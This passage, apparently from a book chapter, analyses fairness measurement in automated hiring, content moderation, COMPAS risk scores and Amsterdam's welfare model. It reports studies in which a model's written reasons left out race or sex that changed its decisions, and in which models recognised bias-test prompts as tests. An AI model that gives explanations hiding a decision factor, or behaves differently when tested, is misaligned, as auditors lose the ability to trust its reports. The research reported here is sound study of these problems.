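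In the mortgage experiment in the last section, an instruction to decide without bias closed the approval gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions also work for hiring when the prompt is simple. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The racial gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11.

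The details of the prompt interacted unpredictably. When the prompt described Meta's culture, three leading models of the time had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back. Removing all diversity language from Meta's description made little difference.

The models' written reasoning did not help detect the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. None of its explanations mentioned race or sex. An employer that kept these explanations as proof of fair treatment would have records of plausible reasons that left out a factor in the decision.

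Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents a text as lists of numbers at each stage of processing, and some combinations of these numbers track race or sex. Suppose one combination averages 4 for Black names and 2 for white names. The researchers' method sets it to the midpoint, 3, for every candidate. In symbols, if **v** is the list of numbers, **u** the direction that tracks the attribute and *c* the midpoint, the method replaces **v** with

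**v** − (**v** · **u** − *c*)**u**.

This method reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. But the method requires access to a model's internals, which an employer that rents a closed model over the internet does not have.

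Newer models do better, at least on simple prompts. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated candidates for jobs, loans and emergency treatment, gave yes-or-no decisions on them or ranked them four at a time. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no clear difference by race in any of the 36 they had planned. When the models ranked candidates, being listed first in the prompt helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference the researchers measured.

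The study also raises doubts about tests that use identical résumés. When four candidates differed only in their names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties may have come from the identical text rather than from recognising the test. Either way, a vendor could report a perfect tie without showing how its model ranks real applicants, whose résumés all differ.

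Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the candidates' qualifications also varied. The models rarely described these as tests in their free-text answers. To check the method's sensitivity, the researchers added artificial biases to the triage rankings, and it reliably detected the large ones but not the smallest. Their prompts also left out the company details that led to bias in Karvonen and Marks's study, so the two sets of results don't conflict. The newer models may be fairer in general, or only in the simple setting where older ones already did well.

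#### Models that favour their own writing

Applicants use language models too. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common and asked several models to rewrite the summary at the top. Each model then judged whether its own summary or the original was better for the same person.

Bias here is the difference between a model's chances of choosing its own version and the human one, after adjusting for writing quality. Across the major models, it ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model picks its own text about 91 times in 100. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Results were more mixed when a model compared its own text with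 another model's.

Quality is hard to adjust for, though the researchers also had people judge a sample of the pairs. The models saw only the summaries, whereas an employer's software would normally read the whole résumé. Telling models to ignore who wrote the text, or combining several models' votes, cut the bias by 17% to 63%. The bias harms applicants who used a different tool or none, and an audit of the kind New York City requires would not test for it, because such audits compare selection rates by race and sex.

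### Where automation improved hiring

None of these studies compares a model with the recruiters it would replace. The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel made a similar comparison in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice system, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

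Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by humans, and were 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. They also reported about half as much gender discrimination. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI.

Because of the random assignment, these differences are good evidence that the AI interviews improved on the baseline. The AI collected information but didn't decide whom to hire, which avoids the problem of training on past selections. The evidence on bias is weaker because it relies on applicants' own reports. The result also may not apply to software that rejects people before anyone talks to them.

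Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tackled the lack of data on unfamiliar candidates. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), they argue that an employer should sometimes interview people about whom it is uncertain, in order to learn. Their algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each candidate's predicted chance of being hired. Suppose an employer has interviewed 400 people with a familiar background and hired 30% of them, and 16 people with an unfamiliar background and hired 25%. If the bonus is one standard error, the scores are

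0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 and 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36,

so the next interview goes to someone from the unfamiliar group. If 400 interviews confirm that the rate there is 25%, the bonus shrinks to 0.02 and the preference disappears.

On past applications to a large US company, this algorithm chose candidates who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters had selected, and more of them were Black or Hispanic. A conventional model also improved the hiring rate but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic candidates. These results were calculated from historical data rather than measured in a live trial. Success meant being hired after an interview, so any bias in the interviewers' judgement would have affected the results.

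### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known legal test of hiring software is a lawsuit against Workday, whose platform many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform since 2017 and has been rejected every time. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

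Mobley's case rests on disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the judge, Rita Lin, earlier dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Workday says the claims are false. In a statement to Reuters, carried in Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company said that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", that it tests for harm to protected groups, and that its tools do not make hiring decisions. The first point, like a lender's assurance that race is not an input, does little to address proxies.

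In 2024 Judge Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday is legally an agent of the employers that use it, meaning that it acts on their behalf. Employers had allegedly delegated a traditional hiring task to the software, which was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". Without this theory, a vendor could blame the employer for a decision, and the employer could blame the vendor's score.

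On 16 May 2025, Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which people aged 40 and over may choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) discusses Candidate Skills Match, a tool that compares an application with the job advertisement and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend candidates, but Lin noted that Workday had promised on its website to help customers "build diverse teams" through "equitable" AI-driven job recommendations. At this stage, Mobley only had to plausibly allege that the applicants had faced a common policy.

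Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected this argument, HR Dive reported. In July 2026, Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of an expanded complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday may be directly liable as an agent under California law for what it does at its headquarters there, even when applicants live in other states. Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, as proxies for disability. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and rejected a new theory based on how Workday hires its own staff, because neither addition had been authorised.

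In September the plaintiffs asked to represent wider classes of applicants, as BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's main arguments:

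- For most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them.
- Two different companies built the three disputed features, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contain no ages, and offered no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

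Much of the dispute is therefore about whether hundreds of employers used one rule or many. The plaintiffs need a common system to sue together, while Workday stresses how much its customers' choices differ. The comparison between employers offers only a weak baseline, because most applications fail at any employer and similar accounts of rejection would be likely even if the software made some difference. Without ages in the data, the plaintiffs have no direct proof of a disparity, but those records cannot rule one out either. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

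### The June 2026 opinion on disparate impact

While the case continued, the federal government turned against the legal theory behind it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley in 2024, citing guidance on AI and hiring that it later deleted. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion against the commission's disparate impact guidelines.

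The Justice Department's opinion would make disparate impact claims much harder to win under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination by race and sex. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, writes that employers would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and offer a less discriminatory alternative that is equally effective.

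A tool that compares a résumé with a job advertisement would probably pass the first test easily. The third test resembles the equal-accuracy standard that Upstart's monitor criticised in lending.

The opinion does not bind the judge in Mobley's case, and it interprets only Title VII. The age discrimination collective action against Workday relies on a separate federal law, and the California claims rely on state law, so both could continue even if the courts adopted the department's view.

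## Choosing which errors to count: content moderation

An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. A social media platform can find out more about its mistakes, because it can re-examine samples of the posts it removed and the posts it left up. It can leave up a post that breaks its rules or remove one that doesn't, but the figures it publishes may cover only one of these mistakes.

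Automated moderation is meant to apply the same rules to billions of posts, with fewer mistakes than tired reviewers make. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its newest systems will help it apply its policies "more accurately and consistently" in languages that 98% of people online speak. It previously covered about 80 languages.

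### How a measure can improve while moderation gets worse

One of Meta's early evidence measures was the proactive rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines it as the number of posts the company found and acted on before any user reported them, divided by all the posts it acted on. If *M* is the number that its systems found first and *U* the number it acted on after user reports, the rate is

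*M* / (*M* + *U*).

The rate for hate speech on Facebook rose from 23.6% to more than 97%, according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). The table uses invented numbers to show three ways such a rate could rise.

| | Machine finds | Acted-on user reports | Proactive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| The machine finds 50 of the reported posts first | 950 | 50 | 95% |
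| The platform ignores half the valid reports | 900 | 50 | 94.7% |
| The machine also removes 900 harmless posts | 1,800 | 100 | 94.7% |

Only the first change is an improvement. The second leaves 50 more harmful posts online, and the third deletes 900 posts that broke no rule, yet all three raise the rate by about the same amount. Meta acknowledges that the rate leaves out every violation it failed to detect. It also notes that a spam attack can temporarily raise the rate even if its detection technology hasn't changed.

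By 2021 Meta was calling a different figure, prevalence, its most important one. Prevalence is the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content, which the company estimates from a sample. A prevalence of 0.07% means 7 of every 10,000 views. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) points out that people often see harmful posts because nobody detected or reported them, and prevalence includes those posts. It would therefore rise if the platform ignored valid reports. But it would not count the 900 wrongful removals, and a platform can lower it by deleting anything doubtful.

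Precision measures the other error, wrongful removal. Meta defines it as the share of removed content that did break the rules. It first published global figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. The same report also puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This second figure counts the same mistakes as a share of hundreds of billions of posts, most of which no one would have thought of removing. At a rate of 0.1%, a platform with 200 billion posts would wrongly remove 200 million of them.

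Before 2025, outsiders had to rely largely on appeals to learn about wrongful removals. Appeals became a much less useful source in 2020, when the pandemic sent many reviewers home and platforms depended more on software. Meta could not always offer an appeal, so it let some users register their disagreement without anyone reviewing the decision. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* explains that the company left these complaints out of its count of appeals from early 2020 to early 2022 because it did not consider an unreviewed complaint an appeal. The definition is reasonable, but it meant that reported appeals could fall because of a shortage of reviewers as easily as because of better decisions.

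### Dialect and the people who label posts

An average error rate also doesn't show whose posts a platform removes. Much of the early research was on African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, describes a 2019 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues examined widely used collections of posts that people had labelled for hate speech. The labels correlated with features of the dialect, and models trained on them were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. Another team found bias in the same direction in all five Twitter datasets it tested.

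These models had the same kind of fault as the hospital software that predicted costs. They learned to predict what annotators would call offensive, and some annotators misjudged the dialect. The review also describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A model trained on their ratings would make both errors against Black users, removing their harmless posts and leaving up abuse directed at them.

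### Language models as moderators

Language models can still have this problem, although they can take in more context than older classifiers. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that adding signs of a speaker's ethnicity could change whether a model classified a text as hateful, though larger models were more stable.

The direction of the error also varies. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the filters that screen requests to image generators, with the same requests written in several English dialects. One filter wrongly flagged 16% of harmless requests in Standard American English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English. Its rate for Indian English was about the same as for Standard American English, and its rate for Jamaican English was lower. Another filter caught less of the toxic content when it was written in dialect. A platform that checked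 only for wrongful removals might choose the second filter and consider the dialect problem solved.

Models also score the same sentences differently. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation system. Scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.94 for hateful sentences about "woke people" and from 0.59 to 0.97 for those about Christians. The scales are not equivalent, so some of these differences might disappear once each platform had chosen its own threshold. But the systems also handled slurs in sentences of praise differently. Two treated the slur as harmful whatever the context, while others gave more weight to the overall sentiment, according to the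 Annenberg School for Communication, where the research took place.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. At least five people from the relevant community labelled each post. The study measured the systems' agreement with the community using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Scores across three slurs ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. The systems did worst on a slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where nearly every score was below zero.

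Most of these systems date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The labels also depend on the annotators' assumption that each post's author belonged to the group. A platform often doesn't know who is writing, and a removal that looks wrong under this assumption could be right if the author was outside the group and used the word as an insult.

Chance and Chang also tested a simple remedy on one system, Google's ShieldGemma, by adding a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The system's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for hostile ones. It correctly identified more of the reclaimed posts, at a greater risk of missing real abuse. The researchers attribute the gain to the system becoming more lenient overall, not better at telling the two uses apart.

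### Meta's change of course in January 2025

Meta deliberately made a similar trade across its whole business. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the change as a return to the company's roots in free expression. He acknowledged that it would catch fewer harmful posts in exchange for removing fewer innocent ones.

The choice resembles the lender's choice of a cut-off. If *h* is the harm of leaving up a post that breaks the rules and *w* is the harm of removing one that doesn't, then by the same reasoning the platform should remove a post when the probability of a violation is above *w* / (*w* + *h*). If the two errors are equally bad, it should remove any post that probably breaks the rules. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad, it should remove a post only when it is more than 80% sure. Data on posts can improve the estimate of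 the probability, but they cannot determine how bad each error is. For this reason, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of automated moderation, calls the choice of cut-off a value choice.

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day. It justified its new choice by estimating that one or two of every ten of these removals may have been wrong (*Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, 2025). The company raised its thresholds, switched off some error-prone automated systems, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. It kept searching for illegal and high-severity content but relied more on users' reports for less severe violations. As a result, its proactive rate, which had earlier been taken as a sign of progress, fell in many policy areas.

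Meta said that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that the company did not explain how it had calculated this. Social Media Today objected that a platform that enforces its rules less will inevitably make fewer mistakes. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a day, 150 of them wrongly, and then drops half of its removals at random. It now wrongly removes 75 posts a day instead of 150, but 15% of its removals are still wrong, and 425 more harmful posts stay up each day.

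Meta appears to have done better than that. Its December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. The comparison is rough because the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of removal.

It is harder to establish how much more harm people saw in exchange. Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, but violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception (see table).

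| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was working to reduce mistaken removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
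| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The figure for the third quarter of 2025 comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Measured prevalence roughly tripled over 18 months, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the increase users would have noticed. If retrained reviewers recognised more of the violent content in the samples, earlier figures may have been too low.

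Changing the rules can also affect the measure. Meta loosened some of its policies on speech in January 2025, and SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that Meta's figures for the following months probably do not reflect what was happening on its platforms. If a platform stops forbidding an insult, posts that contain it no longer count as violations, so prevalence falls even if people see the same posts.

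Opinion on the change was divided. Inserra (2025), of the libertarian Cato Institute, praised it in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics* for supporting a culture of freer expression. Platformer took the opposite view in its title, *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated systems had made many mistakes. But EFF (2025) pointed to reports that some of those mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content, and hoped Meta would loosen its restrictions evenly, not just for disputed topics in US politics.

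The change was not in itself proxy gaming, because Meta announced the trade-off. It would have moved bias if the people who regained their posts belonged to different groups from those who now faced more abuse. Global averages for precision and prevalence cannot show whether that happened.

### Replacing reviewers in 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation and more on advanced AI, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports. By June, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times's sources said the main motive was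 to save money, which Meta denies.

Meta says that in its tests the new models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more real violations. If so, they reduced both kinds of error at once, which a platform cannot do just by moving a threshold. For adult sexual solicitation, Meta reports that its systems caught more than twice as many violations as people and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Few of the companies in earlier sections offered such comparisons with people.

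The overall error rate can still fall while some users face more mistakes. Suppose human reviewers make 900 mistakes in widely spoken languages and 100 in all others, and a model makes 750 and 120. The total falls by 13%, from 1,000 to 870, but mistakes in the less common languages rise by a fifth. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian investigation in which Meta staff said that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users find it harder than before to get a mistake corrected. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers, so they could inherit those reviewers' biases, as hiring software has done.

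The Guardian also cited a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, that recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026 (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). A group like this counts the cases it hears about, so some of the rise may come from more people reporting to it. Meta denies any political bias and says users can appeal.

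The EU's Digital Services Act provides some of the missing detail by requiring the largest platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation for each official EU language. Meta has published reports on Facebook under the law, including one for April to September 2024. These data can show that a system works worse in one official language than in another. They need not cover Arabic or Turkish, which many people in the EU speak but are not official EU languages, and a single figure for English cannot show differences between dialects. If a platform estimates its errors from successful appeals, the figure also leaves out errors affecting people who didn't know how to appeal or didn't think it worth the trouble.

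### Whose judgement counts as correct

Every error rate in this section depends on someone's decision about which posts break the rules. Almost any two reviewers would agree about a scam link, but reviewers often disagree about other posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers gave the same policy to several models that read both text and images, and two of the researchers then judged the cases on which the models differed. Agreement between these two judges was low, with a kappa of only 0.27. They preferred one model's answers in 89% of disputes over whether something was merely sexual or pornographic, but in only 62% of disputes over whether it was figurative or pornographic.

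Suppose a model removes 30 posts. One panel of reviewers thinks all 30 break the rules, while another considers ten of them jokes between friends. The model's precision is 100% according to the first panel and 67% according to the second. A majority vote would produce a single number, but it would depend on who was on the panel. Meta's measured prevalence rose after it retrained its reviewers, a real example of how much labellers can matter.

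Such posts have no neutral error rate, but a platform can still publish a useful one if it states which rule it applied and who judged the sample. It could also report results separately for panels from different communities, which would reveal cases like the reclaimed slurs, where the people a rule is meant to protect disagree with the moderator. The platform would still have to choose which panel to follow, and fairness measures can conflict even when everyone accepts the same labels.

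Software may also make these disagreements harder to notice. *The Gray Area* (2026) examined cases that divided the volunteer moderators of Reddit, a network of discussion forums. Language models matched the moderators' decisions more consistently on removed posts than on approved ones. A forum that automated these decisions might therefore lose posts that its moderators would have kept.

Meta says that people will continue to handle the most nuanced decisions, but a platform first has to identify those cases. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* warns that a model's low confidence may not identify them, because the model can be most confident about posts that divide human readers, such as satire, coded language and reclaimed slurs. It recommends choosing posts for human review with a signal that developers have tested against actual disagreement between people.

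## Correcting one fairness measure: welfare checks and reoffending scores

When Meta changed its moderation policy in 2025, it reduced one kind of mistake and accepted more of another. Courts and welfare offices face a harder choice, because critics may ask them to treat several groups equally on several measures at once. If the groups differ in how often people reoffend, or how often they make serious errors in a benefit application, making results equal on one measure usually makes them unequal on another. Correcting one gap can therefore widen another that the office doesn't measure.

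### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess defendants, scores each person from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the following two years. *Machine Bias*, its report, found that among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a score above 4, which ProPublica counted as high-risk. Among people who did reoffend, the tool had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low-risk.

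Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, defended it with a different measure. It found that about the same share of the people the tool had flagged reoffended in each group. Meta calls this share precision, and statisticians call it the positive predictive value. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, repeated the analysis on 6,150 of the defendants and found that both ProPublica and Northpointe had calculated correctly. Some critics had said ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low and suggested 7, but the error rates also differed substantially at 7.

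ProPublica made a mistake in assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted the positive predictive values, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that a simple equation connects the two sides' measures. It has four terms, each calculated separately for each group:

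- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV) / PPV people wrongly. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives

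FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for an invented tool with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Reoffend | 900 (30%) | 1,500 (50%) |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 630 | 1,050 |
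| Flagged, but don't reoffend | 420 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 420 / 2,100 = 20% | 700 / 1,500 = 46.7% |

A court could require a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. By the same equation, if the PPV stayed at 60%, the tool would have to miss 70% of the reoffenders in group B instead of 30%, so the gap between the groups would move from false positives to missed reoffenders.

In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, these rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. The equation shows that Northpointe could not have equalised all three measures, but it doesn't show that the gap had to be as large as it was. Both base rates are also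 probably too high, because they count rearrests, which are a faulty measure of crime, and come from data that ProPublica assembled wrongly.

The effect of the gap in false positive rates depends on what a court does with the score. Suppose a high-risk label means 12 months in jail and a low-risk label means 2. At ProPublica's rates of 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.23 for white defendants, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 10 × (0.45 − 0.23) = 2.2 months more than their white counterparts. Chouldechova points out that some programmes use scores to offer support. In those programmes, the higher false positive rate would bring Black defendants extra help.

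### A more general theorem

COMPAS produces a score, and courts can use it without choosing a single cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group, so a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk in both.
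2. People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason is short. Let *x* be the average score of people who don't reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

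(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which is the same as *p* / (1 − *p*) = *x* / (1 − *y*).

For example, if *x* is 0.3 and *y* is 0.7, the base rate must be 50%. Two groups with the same *x* and *y* must therefore have the same base rate, unless the tool is perfect. In that case *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so the right-hand side becomes 0 / 0 and any base rate is possible.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. Replacing the software with a judge does not avoid the conflict, because the theorem applies equally to risk estimates made without software. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up.

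Although the theorem rules out equality on every measure, a tool can still improve on all of them. If better information raised the invented tool's PPV from 60% to 80% in both groups and the FNR stayed at 30%, the false positive rates would fall to 7.5% and 17.5%. The gap would shrink from 26.7 percentage points to 10, and neither group would do worse on any measure.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

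The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefit fraud. An algorithm had helped decide whom to suspect. Amsterdam began designing its own welfare algorithm, Smart Check, in 2019, and hoped to avoid similar false accusations.

Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the model and the city's internal documents. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. An investigation can involve demands for bank statements, a summons to a meeting or a home visit, so wrongly flagging someone harms them even if they later receive the benefit.

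Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for protected attributes, such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how each input affects a score. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, and people made all the decisions after that.

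Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model therefore learned from staff's judgements about which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that these judgements were subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

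The city consulted the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. Its objections led the city to drop some inputs, including age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that such an intrusive system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### Four ways to measure one model

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The results depended on the measure. The table uses Lighthouse's figures for the original model, and a "sound" application is one that did not warrant investigation.

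| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applications that were sound | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The second row suggests bias against Dutch applicants, and the other three suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It thought the second measure focused too narrowly on efficiency.

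However, the third measure can show no gap between groups even when their false positive rates differ. It equals the false positive rate (last row) multiplied by the share of the group's applications that are sound. The figures imply that this share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, the gap on its chosen measure would have been zero, but it would still have flagged 28% of Dutch applicants with sound applications and 37% of non-Dutch ones.

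The model did badly even on the city's chosen measure. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### The correction

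To fix the bias by nationality, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom have the label "investigation worthy", and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom have it. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 brings both totals to 50. Doing the reverse for the applicants without the label keeps the groups the same size. Signs of nationality then become less useful for predicting the label.

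This worked on the measure the city had chosen. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, said the model treated groups "more equally than it does now" on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes this claim and omits the results of the later pilot.

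Another gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in the share of flags that were wrong, grew substantially, which is the kind of conflict Chouldechova's equation predicts. Parents who cared for children full-time were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and this gap, which the city had not checked for, also grew. The increase for parents was not mathematically inevitable, but reweighting by nationality changes how the model uses every input related to nationality, including some that may also be related to having children.

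### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one.

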